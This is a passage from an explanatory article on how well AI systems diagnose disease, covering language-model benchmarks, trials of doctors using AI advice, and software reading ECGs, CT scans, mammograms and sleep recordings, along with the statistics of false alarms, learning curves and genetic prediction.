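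The top score has barely changed since then. With o3 and no limit on spending, MAI-DxO scored 81.9% in 2025, or 85.5% with several panels run in parallel, and it scored 83.2% in the 2026 paper. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best in the newer study, and that most of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, though the five-part arrangement also contributed. The arrangement helps good models less. In the 2025 preprint, it added 11 points on average across the models, but only about 3 to o3.

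The primary care results don't show a simple advantage for newer models either. Doctorina ran mainly on o3 and GPT-5, which are older than the four models it was compared with, but it had the highest score. The comparison is a poor test of the models themselves, because Doctorina gives its models specialised instructions, while the other four received one sentence telling them to pretend to be a doctor.

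A plateau near 83% could mean that no one could solve the remaining cases from the published file, or that the judge is marking some correct answers wrong. It could also mean that models from the same period fail on the same hard cases and that later models will solve them. Scores also flatten when they approach a test's maximum, as they did on the six vignettes, but here about one case in six is still marked wrong. None of these studies included the models released in autumn 2026, so the plateau may already be out of date.

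### Curated cases and missing senses

Doctors who write up a case for a journal select the relevant findings and already know that the case has an interesting answer. Nori and colleagues admit that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false alarms. A system that suspects scurvy in everyone with sore gums would do well on such a test but would raise many false alarms in a dental clinic.

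Tests on real records give a partial answer. The Boston emergency notes were unedited, and o1 still outperformed the doctors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of AI and doctors, including one by Ferber and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents worked through stored emergency records. On 311 cases, the AI was right in 87.8% and ten physicians in 78.1%. The AI's lead was smaller than on the journal cases, and the test covered only eight diseases.

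Older evidence is less favorable to AI. Nkansah and colleagues cite an evaluation in which language models did worse than physicians on cases from real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step. They also cite a review of 83 studies that found no overall difference between generative AI and physicians, but found that AI did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers rated about three quarters of those studies at high risk of bias. Many of the models in this older work were much weaker than today's, so the results are limited evidence of how good AI could become.

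Another complaint, made by Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, is that Brodeur's test had no images, no heart tracings and "no patient in front of you". The physicians also had only text, so the test fairly compares how well each reasons from a record. But it probably understates doctors' accuracy at the bedside, where they can see that a patient is grey and sweating. In a study by Saab and colleagues (2026), included in the *Nature Medicine* comment, an AI system that also received skin photographs and heart tracings had the right diagnosis among its first three in 80% of consultations with actors, compared with 68% for family doctors. The doctors had to consult by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them.

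In the same collection of comments, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that nobody has analysed which of the 76 patients o1 got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among old people or people who speak little English, doctors would be the safer choice for that group, but the average would not show it.

### When doctors receive the advice

The AI systems described so far worked alone. In several randomised trials, doctors answered written cases with or without an AI system's help, which shows how much of the system's accuracy carried over to the doctors' answers. Brodeur and colleagues reused the human scores from the first two trials below, both by Goh and colleagues, but the management figures here are averages, not medians. McDuff and colleagues ran the third trial, and the fourth is the ALLIANCE trial of 2026.

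| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Journal cases, Google model, ten guesses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Rheumatic diseases, Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the first trial, GPT-4 outscored doctors by 18 points, but doctors who used it improved by only 2. In the second trial, using AI closed nearly the whole gap, and in the third about half. A more accurate adviser therefore does not automatically make its user more accurate. Doctors have to recognise when the advice is right, which is difficult in exactly the cases they would have got wrong.

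In the ALLIANCE trial, reported in a preprint, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three patients from published case reports. Half, chosen at random, could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool cleared for medical use in Europe. The others could use anything except language models, according to the registration entry on Syfrah.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that doctors with an AI tool and doctors without it improved by about the same amount after consulting their resources. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the tool and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. Doctors with the tool took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206.

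MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the tool on its own was right 33.3% of the time. That was no better than doctors using ordinary references, so doctors could not become more accurate by adopting its answers. The trial is good evidence that this product saves time, but it provides little evidence about what a better system would do. It also showed a risk of overconfidence, since doctors who used the tool were on average 57% confident in diagnoses that were right a third of the time.

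An earlier trial from the same research group had the opposite result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They took longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287. The students may have checked the model's suggestions more carefully than the doctors did, or had more to learn from them.

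All of these participants were diagnosing patients on paper. Taylor and colleagues studied live care in a hospital emergency department that introduced an AI tool to support triage. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) reports that nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. These improvements do not establish that more patients survived or recovered. Microsoft's results come entirely from simulation, but 字母榜 reports that the company now plans a study at an American medical centre in which real patients will talk to the system.

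### Probabilities and the threshold for treating

More accurate diagnosis may fail to improve patients' health because doctors don't need to be certain before they treat. Suppose that a treatment does 9 units of good to a person who has the disease and 1 unit of harm to a person who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, the expected benefit of treating is 9p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 10%. In general, if the benefit is B and the harm is H, it makes sense to treat when

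p > H/(B + H)

A better estimate of p helps a patient only if it moves p across this threshold. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a doctor cannot tell which ones. The doctor puts everyone's risk at 40% and treats them all. A better reasoner divides them into 500 people with a risk of 20% and 500 with a risk of 60%. Diagnostic accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but both groups are above the threshold, so everyone still gets the treatment and nobody is better off.

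Suppose an even better reasoner can divide the same patients into 500 with a risk of 4% and 500 with a risk of 76%. Accuracy rises to 86%, and the first group is no longer treated. In that group, 480 people without the disease avoid 1 unit of harm each, while 20 people with the disease lose 9 units of benefit each, for a net gain of 300 units. The gain also depends on how far the corrected estimate is past the treatment threshold. Correcting a patient's estimated risk from 9% to 11% changes the decision but gains only 0.1 units on average.

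Brodeur and colleagues compared GPT-4 and o1-preview with 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had estimated probabilities of disease for the same five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models' did. Where clinicians' estimates fall on both sides of a treatment threshold, identical patients will get different care depending on whom they see, and a consistent, accurate estimate would help some of them.

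Other patients get the right care despite a wrong diagnosis. In 14 of the Polish cases, Doctorina's first diagnosis was wrong, but reviewers rated both its tests and its treatment as good or excellent. In another 23, its diagnosis was right, but reviewers rated its tests or its treatment below good. Emergency doctors often must decide how urgent a case is, whether to admit the patient and what to do immediately before anyone knows the diagnosis. The model's lead of nine patients at triage would have improved care only for those whose correct diagnosis called for a different decision at that point.

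## Signals in scans and tracings that doctors cannot read

Most of the comparisons so far used written records, so both doctors and AI systems started from findings that someone had already noticed and written down. A scan or heart tracing contains far more detail than the report written about it. If trained people already extract most of the useful information, software that reads the recording directly should do little better.

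### Learning from a better test

Researchers can train software to read heart tracings by taking the label, the answer the software learns to give, from a better test instead of from cardiologists, whose mistakes it would copy. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and quick, but it doesn't show the heart itself. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, shows the valves and muscle moving. Many patients have had both tests, so researchers can give the software only the ECG and train it to predict what the echocardiogram showed.

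*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program was trained on photographs of the eye. The program was a long series of calculations containing 22 million adjustable numbers, which started at random values. For each photograph in turn, the program made a prediction, and the training procedure compared it with the label and changed the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The researchers stopped training when predictions for a separate group of patients no longer improved.

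Software can be trained on scans or tracings without anyone knowing which feature matters, or even whether any does, so the accuracy of human readers doesn't limit the software's. Its accuracy is limited by how closely the recording is related to the disease. By the data-processing inequality, if a leaking heart valve leaves no trace in the ECG, no amount of training will let the software detect the leak from the ECG.

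### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Poplin and colleagues at Google trained their program on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They tested it on 12,026 other people from a British research project and 999 from American eye-screening clinics. It distinguished men from women almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. In the British group, its age estimates were off by about 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

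The researchers did not ask eye doctors to try the same task, so there is no human score to compare. But they write that people had not thought these traits were present or measurable in such photographs. Although a doctor has no need to learn a patient's sex from a retina, the result matters because the reference answer is reliable, the signal is strong, and specialists examine this kind of picture every day.

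The photographs were much less informative about future heart disease. When the program predicted who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years, its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator and 0.66 for age alone. Much of the program's apparent predictive ability may have come from estimating people's age, which it could do from the photographs. Only 150 people in the test had such an event, so even the difference between 0.66 and 0.70 could be due to chance.

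### Weak hearts in an ordinary ECG

Pierre Elias of Columbia University led the development of EchoNext, a program that learned to detect structural heart disease from more than a million pairs of electrocardiograms and echocardiograms. Structural heart disease includes faulty valves, thickened muscle and weak pumping. Elias told reporters that medical students learn that "you can't detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram" (Lapid, Reuters).

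Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that EchoNext was right 77% of the time and 13 cardiologists 64% of the time. Seeing EchoNext's risk score raised the cardiologists' accuracy to 69%, so they again closed only part of the gap with a more accurate program. The comparison suggests that cardiologists miss a good deal of what an ECG contains. It doesn't measure how well they detect heart disease in practice because, as ICNS points out, these 13 had no medical history and could not examine the patients.

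Randomised trials have tested whether this extra information leads to more diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials with 37,467 participants in the United States, Taiwan and Nigeria. The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main chamber that is pumped out with each beat, and a low value means a weak heart. Doctors who received the AI's reading of the ECG made 36% more new diagnoses of a low ejection fraction than doctors who did not, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened.

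In the Taiwanese trial, described in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the AI's help and 1.1% without it. Yet almost the same share of patients had an echocardiogram, 17.1% and 17.3% respectively. The AI's reading of the electrocardiogram, a cheap test, seems to have helped doctors find more weak hearts by choosing better whom to scan.

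The combined evidence is weaker than Ahmed and colleagues suggest in their text, where they call its certainty high. In their summary table they rate it low, partly because the doctors knew which patients had an AI result. In the Nigerian trial, everyone in the AI group also had an echocardiogram at the start, which would have revealed weak hearts whatever the AI result was. The Taiwanese result does not have this echocardiogram problem. Neither finding shows that patients lived longer.

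### Tumours that radiologists miss

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Radiologists prefer to look for it on CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes tumours stand out. Hospitals also take many CT scans without dye, often for unrelated reasons. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* that people had long thought it impossible to identify this cancer on such scans.

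Their program, PANDA, learned from the plain scans of 3,208 patients. The labels came from laboratory examination of tissue removed in surgery or, for people without the disease, from two years of follow-up. Experts also outlined each tumour on the patient's contrast scan, and software transferred the outline to the plain scan. PANDA therefore learned to locate tumours on plain scans, where the experts could hardly have outlined them.

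The researchers then tested PANDA and two groups of radiologists on 291 patients, 108 of whom had the cancer. The radiologists' figures below are averages, calculated from the differences that Cao and colleagues report.

| | Scans used | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Plain | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| 33 radiologists | Plain | 58.5% | 91.0% |
| 15 pancreas specialists | Plain and contrast | 79.6% | 96.8% |

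PANDA's sensitivity was 34 points higher than that of the 33 radiologists, partly because radiologists do not normally train to find pancreatic tumours on plain scans. Its 13-point lead over the specialists is harder to explain, because they had the same plain scans plus the contrast scans and still identified fewer cancers. So even these specialists performed well below what the evidence allowed.

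Some of the signals PANDA used were visible to people. Chest scans often cut off the lower part of the pancreas, so a tumour may lie outside the image. PANDA still flagged 75% of the patients whose cancer was out of view, by detecting secondary signs such as a widened pancreatic duct. A radiologist can see a widened duct too, but may not look for one when the patient came in about a cough.

AI's advantage appears smaller on scans designed for the purpose. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, an October 2026 review, describes the PANORAMA test, in which 68 radiologists and an AI system read contrast scans. The AI's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88.

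Another program, REDMOD, looks for the disease before a tumour is visible by measuring hundreds of features of the tissue's texture and structure. Mayo Clinic researchers collected nearly 2,000 CT scans that radiologists had originally read as normal, including scans of people who later developed pancreatic cancer. REDMOD flagged 73% of the later cancers, a median of about 16 months before diagnosis. That was nearly twice the share that specialists found when they reread the same scans, and almost three times the share for scans made more than two years before diagnosis. The researchers checked the results against who later developed the cancer, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the scans.

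These tests used stored scans, and PANDA's advantage shrank when it was compared with everything doctors do in a hospital. Cao and colleagues ran PANDA, and later an upgraded version, on the scans of 20,530 consecutive patients, of whom 76 had the most common form of pancreatic cancer. Of those cancers, the software found only two that doctors had not diagnosed at the patient's first visit. Doctors could also ask about symptoms and order a contrast scan, so they had less need for the hidden signal in the plain scan. PANDA would presumably help most with people nobody suspects of having cancer.

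The Decoder reports that a trial at a hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, has used PANDA on more than 180,000 scans since November 2024. A registry entry copied by BiotechHunter's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* describes a trial of the upgraded version that is due to enrol one million people and finish in October 2026. The review from that month found no imaging study showing that such software leads to earlier-stage diagnosis or longer survival. Mayo Clinic is now testing REDMOD on patients at elevated risk and will count false alarms as well as early detections.

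### Disease risk from one night's sleep

A sleep clinic records a patient's brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing for a whole night. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* notes that doctors often reduce the recording to one number, the apnea-hypopnea index, which measures how often breathing stops or becomes shallow. This may leave much of the useful information in the recording unused.

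Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a program called SleepFM on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people. It first learned, without labels, to match signals recorded from the same person at the same time, such as brain waves and breathing. The researchers then trained it on diagnoses from Stanford patients' health records and tested it on 5,019 other patients. They compared it with a simpler model that used only age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index. The table gives the AUC for events within six years, averaged over the diseases in each group.

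| | Personal details only | Sleep recording, age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Neurological diseases | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Diseases of the circulation | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Cancers | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The recording clearly adds information, especially for diseases of the brain, which is plausible because it measures brain waves. But the scores for single diseases can look more impressive than they are. SleepFM's AUC for prostate cancer was 0.90. Only men get prostate cancer, so in a group that is half women, ranking every man above every woman, with random order within each sex, would already give an AUC of 0.75. Taking age into account would raise it further.

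The simpler model is also a weak comparison, because a family doctor knows about a patient's smoking, blood pressure and existing illnesses, and would probably predict better than a model without those facts. Thapa and colleagues did not compare SleepFM with doctors. They counted a disease as new if it first appeared in the records more than seven days after the recording, so some of the "predicted" diseases were probably present that night. Detecting those diseases before anyone had recorded them is still what a diagnostician should do. Most of the patients had come to a sleep clinic because someone suspected a problem, and healthy sleepers might give different results.

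### Shortcuts and new hospitals

Software can score well without learning anything about disease, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose researchers collect scans of cancer patients from a cancer hospital and scans of healthy people from a check-up clinic that uses a different scanner. A program could get every answer right just by recognising the scanner, and testing it on more patients from the same two places would not reveal this. At a third hospital, where sick and healthy people are scanned on the same machine, its accuracy would fall to chance.

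Cao and colleagues guarded against shortcuts by using similar scan settings for patients with and without tumours. They then tested PANDA at nine other hospitals in China, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, where its AUC for detecting tumours and other abnormalities was 0.984, compared with 0.996 at the original hospital. A program that relied on one hospital's scanner would have done far worse. The test on consecutive patients is further evidence against a shortcut, because healthy and sick people had gone through the same hospital's ordinary routine. Such a shortcut is also unlikely when a program identifies sex from retinal photographs, because clinics use the same cameras for men and women.

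A smaller drop at new hospitals is common. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) took a public version of EchoNext that had been trained on patients in New York and tested it on 45,878 patients in Boston. Its AUC for structural heart disease as a whole was 0.820 on the New York test set and 0.790 in Boston. The AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.783 for a narrowed aortic valve but stayed at 0.806 for a leaking mitral valve. A program that outperforms doctors at its home hospital may therefore have a smaller lead elsewhere, and the lead may vary by disease.

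The program's estimates of the risk of having any structural heart disease were about right on average. In Boston they averaged 44%, and 47% of the patients had one. But in both cities the program greatly overstated the risk of each particular disease. In Boston, its average estimate for a narrowed aortic valve was 40%, when only 5% of patients had one. The AUC does not reflect this error because it depends only on how the program ranks patients. A doctor who ordered a scan whenever the stated risk of a narrowed valve passed a set threshold would scan far too many patients. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected the error with a simple adjustment based on how common each disease had been in the training data, so the error came more from the scale of the program's estimates than from its reading of the ECG.

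### False alarms when a disease is rare

Even an accurate program raises mostly false alarms when few people have the disease. Cao and colleagues estimate that if the upgraded version of PANDA screened 100,000 adults, of whom about 13 would have pancreatic cancer, it would find 11 of the 13. Its specificity was 99.9%, so it would also flag about one in every 1,000 people without the cancer, or 100 people. Only about one in ten of the 111 people flagged would have cancer. The next table shows the results if the program still found 11 cancers but had a lower specificity.

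| Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms | Flagged people who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 11 | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 11 | 1,000 | 1 in 92 |
| 88% | 11 | 12,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

PANDA makes 102 mistakes, 100 false alarms and two missed cancers, whereas telling everybody that they are healthy makes only 13. The program is still far more useful, because a flagged person next has a better scan rather than going straight to surgery. Cao and colleagues estimate that in Shanghai the ten follow-up examinations needed to confirm one cancer would cost between $1,264 and $1,685. They add that doctors recommend mammograms even though only 4.4% of positive results turn out to be breast cancer.

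The last row is closer to REDMOD, the program that looks for cancer before a tumour is visible. Particle.news' *Mayo Clinic AI Finds Preclinical Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT*, a news summary, puts its specificity at about 88%, which would be far too low for screening the general public. Mayo Clinic intends it for people at high risk, such as those who have recently developed diabetes. If 1% of such a group were developing the cancer, a program with 73% sensitivity and 88% specificity would find 730 cancers among 100,000 people and raise 11,880 false alarms. About one flagged person in 17 would have the disease. A higher specificity would help much more, but it may not be possible if some healthy pancreases look just like those in which cancer is starting.

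### The gain in breast screening

Some of the best evidence of how much such software helps in practice comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested it in a large randomised trial. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) either with two readers each, as usual, or with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

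*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the first analysis, which covered 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a borderline difference that could have been due to chance. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in both groups. In a later analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and did 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

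Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These are a good test of what screening missed because they come to light without anyone rereading the original mammogram. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial established that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, without proving that it was better. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

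The gain was much smaller than PANDA's lead over radiologists on plain scans. Breast radiologists train for this task, and two of them usually check each mammogram. The software assisted radiologists in the trial, so the results do not show how well it would do alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran a Google system by itself on 115,973 stored British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. It detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, but it raised slightly more false alarms. When they tried it on new mammograms at 12 sites, its threshold for raising an alarm needed resetting.

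Mammogram software may already be approaching a limit. Several systems from different developers have reached an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93 on Norwegian mammograms, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* suggests this may be a plateau. The same study compared two versions of one program. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The programs may all be missing the same signs, but some of the remaining interval cancers were probably too small to show on the mammogram or had not yet begun to grow.

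## What more patients and more cross-correlation add

Mammogram programs may have stopped improving because further images have little left to teach them. The learning curve describes how this happens. In its usual form,

error = c + a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of patients a method has learned from and c is the floor, the error that remains however large n becomes. The other two numbers determine how large the avoidable error is at first (a) and how quickly it shrinks (b). According to *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), researchers proposed a curve of this kind for AI models in 2022, with irreducible error as its floor. A method too crude to express the true pattern has a higher floor of its own, and more patients will not bring it down.

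### Diminishing and delayed returns

In an invented example, a diagnostic question has an error floor of 10% and an exponent b of 0.3, and a method misdiagnoses 20% of patients after learning from 10,000.

| Patients learned from | Error | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 15% | 5 points |
| 1 million | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10 million | 11.3% | 1.3 points |
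| 100 million | 10.6% | 0.6 points |

Each tenfold increase in patients roughly halves the avoidable error. The first 90,000 extra patients remove 5 percentage points of error, and the last 90 million remove about 0.6. So for a common question, adding records to a pool that is already very large improves accuracy little, but doctors may be less accurate than a method trained on such a pool. A doctor who was wrong about 20% of these patients would have 10 percentage points of avoidable error, and a method that had learned from a million patients would avoid three quarters of it.

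A doctor who sees 10,000 patients in a career has about a 2% chance of seeing a disease that affects one person in 500,000. Hinton's imagined doctor with 100 million patients would have seen about 200 cases, as many as an ordinary doctor sees of a disease that affects one patient in 50. By the time seeing more patients barely improves a doctor's answers to common questions, the doctor has only begun to learn about the rare disease.

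Diagnosing all 200 of those people correctly would raise accuracy across the 100 million by only 0.0002 percentage points. But if 5,000 diseases were each this rare, one patient in 100 would have one of them, and these diseases together could account for a noticeable share of the errors that remain once doctors diagnose common diseases well.

"More data" can also mean more facts about each patient, which may lower the floor itself. "Cross-correlating" can mean combining the same facts with a more complex method.

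### What 5.4 million genomes say about height

Height is a good test of how much data from more people helps, because it is easy to measure and geneticists have studied it in enormous numbers of people. They look for variants, places in the genome where people differ by a single letter of DNA, and add up the small effects of many variants to get a score. They usually judge the score by how much of the variation in height it explains.

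The first genetic studies of height, with more than 50,000 people in total, explained about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a 2010 study of more than 180,000 people explained about 10%. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 variants that explained 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry. A score that used about 1.1 million variants explained 45%. Geneticists had expected common variants to explain 40% to 50% in total, so there was little left to find among them.

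The last stretch of the curve was very flat for people of European ancestry, but people of other ancestries still had much to gain from more data. When the European sample grew from 2.5 million people to 4 million, the variants identified rose from 7,020 to 9,863, but the share of variation explained rose by less than 2.7 percentage points. For people of other ancestries, who made up about a quarter of the full sample, the best scores explained only 14% to 24%. Adding about a million of them improved prediction across ancestries by more than 3.4 points.

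Cross-correlation needs so many people partly because it produces false leads. Yengo and colleagues tested about 1.4 million variants. If they had accepted every association with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they would have expected about 69,000 false ones even if no variant affected height. So they required a probability below one in 20 million, a threshold that a weak effect can meet only in a very large sample. Finding an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. This supports the claim that researchers find the strong associations first and that later ones add less.

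Even a score that explains 45% of the variation in height predicts one person's height rather loosely. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 5.2 centimetres. Yengo and colleagues found that the average height of a person's parents explains about 44% of the variation, so measuring both parents is about as informative as a score derived from millions of genomes. Combining the score with the parents' average height explained 55%. The score adds information because it can differ between siblings, while their parents' average height is the same.

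Diseases may require much larger samples than height. Yengo and colleagues estimate that geneticists would need about 10 million people to get as close to the limit for inflammatory bowel disease as they have for height, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index. These projections assume that an earlier forecasting method underestimated the samples needed for these traits by the same proportion as it did for height.

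### Why genes alone cannot settle most diagnoses

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. No prediction from genes alone can explain more than this share, however many genomes it draws on. Twin studies put the heritability of height at about 80%. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* estimates 74% for height from people's DNA, with rarer variants contributing about 8 percentage points. Its estimate for body mass index is 31%, so even a perfect genetic score would leave more than two thirds of the variation in body mass index unexplained.

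Identical twins show the same limit. They have almost the same genome, so a predictor that uses only genes must give both twins the same answer. Whenever one twin gets a disease and the other does not, the predictor is wrong about one of them.

If 1% of people get a disease, then 200 people in a group of 10,000 pairs of identical twins will get it. If the twin of a person with the disease also has it 30% of the time, both twins will be ill in 30 pairs and only one will be ill in 140 pairs. Predicting that everyone will stay healthy would be wrong for 200 people. The best possible genetic predictor would still be wrong for at least 140, because it would have to make the same prediction for both twins in each pair where only one gets ill. Those twins differ because of their surroundings, their habits or chance, which a better analysis of their genomes could not reveal.

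The limit is much looser for diseases caused by a single faulty gene, which helps explain why sequencing solved so many of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network's cases. It also applies only to genetic information. Once one twin falls ill, a blood test or scan may immediately show the difference between them.

### Simple and complex methods

A traditional way to predict disease from a table of facts is logistic regression. It gives each fact a weight, adds the weighted facts together and converts the total into a probability p:

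log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a fact such as age or blood pressure, and each b is its weight. In this basic form, smoking adds the same amount to the total whether a patient is 30 or 70. More complex machine-learning methods can detect that one fact matters only when another is present.

In principle, a method that considers signs together can predict disease far better than basic regression. Suppose people have a disease whenever they have exactly one of two signs, and never when they have both or neither. If all four combinations are equally common, basic regression gives everyone a risk of 50%, while a method that considers the signs together is always right. How much this helps in practice depends on how often real diseases behave like this.

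In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the two approaches. According to *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, they found no conclusive evidence that machine learning was better, and many of the studies were of poor quality. A separate review of models that predict five-year survival with breast cancer found negligible improvement.

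Later results from ordinary clinical tables are similar. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87). The machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 but varied more (range 0.65 to 0.98), probably because many were trained on too few patients. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults taking HIV drugs, logistic regression ranked patients slightly better than the complex methods.

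According to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, machine learning is clearly better with images and text, but its advantage on tables of clinical facts is inconsistent, and more complete and accurate data would probably help more than a more complex method. One likely reason for the difference is that people chose each column in a table because it was informative by itself, whereas a single pixel in a scan means almost nothing without the pixels around it.

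Larger models do not always do better on raw recordings either. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* cites a comparison in which ECG models with only a few million parameters matched or outperformed much larger ones.

These comparisons suggest that better statistical methods won't extract far more from the usual 10 or 20 clinical facts. They are weaker evidence about what those methods could extract from a whole medical record, which contains thousands of events in a particular order.

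### Models trained on whole health records

Epic, the health-records company, has built the largest models of this kind. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family called Comet, which uses the records of 118 million patients. The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and gaps in time, and trained the model to predict the next event. Comet estimates a patient's risk by simulating many continuations of their history. If heart failure appears in six of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 10%.

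Comet improved steadily with scale, and Waxler and colleagues report that performance on most tasks had not yet plateaued. But all three versions drew on the same pool of patients. The larger versions had more parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained for longer, with the largest going through the records about 12 times. The improvement therefore shows that the smaller models had not used all the information in the records. It does not show that adding more patients would improve the results further.

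*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which has 4.3 billion parameters and uses data from 191 million patients. The table gives the AUC for predicting who will develop a disease for the first time within two years. The first column of scores is for the best of several conventional methods that Waxler and colleagues trained separately for each disease.

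| New disease within two years | Best single-disease method | Comet, 62 million parameters | Comet, 1 billion | Successor, 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | 0.828 | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.841 |
| Heart failure | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
| Dementia | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| Asthma | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.769 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.822 | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.807 |
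| Heart attack | 0.852 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.816 |

The average over the six diseases rose from 0.816 to 0.839 within the Comet family, and then only to 0.844 with its successor. This smaller gain is weak evidence of a limit. The successor used only 2.2 times as much computing as the largest Comet, while the largest Comet used about 200 times as much as the smallest. Two thirds of the added patients were children, but the table is about adults. The differences between the last two columns are also small enough to be chance.

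The single-disease methods still have the highest AUC for four of the six diseases, so these models have not reached the ceiling. Their AUC may be lower partly because they estimate risk by counting how often a person falls ill in 60 simulations. Someone with a 1% risk would fall ill in none of them about 55% of the time, and would then look the same as someone with no risk. Waxler and colleagues suspect that more simulations would help. On a measure that gives more weight to how many of the flagged people become ill, the largest Comet model beat the single-disease methods on all six diseases.

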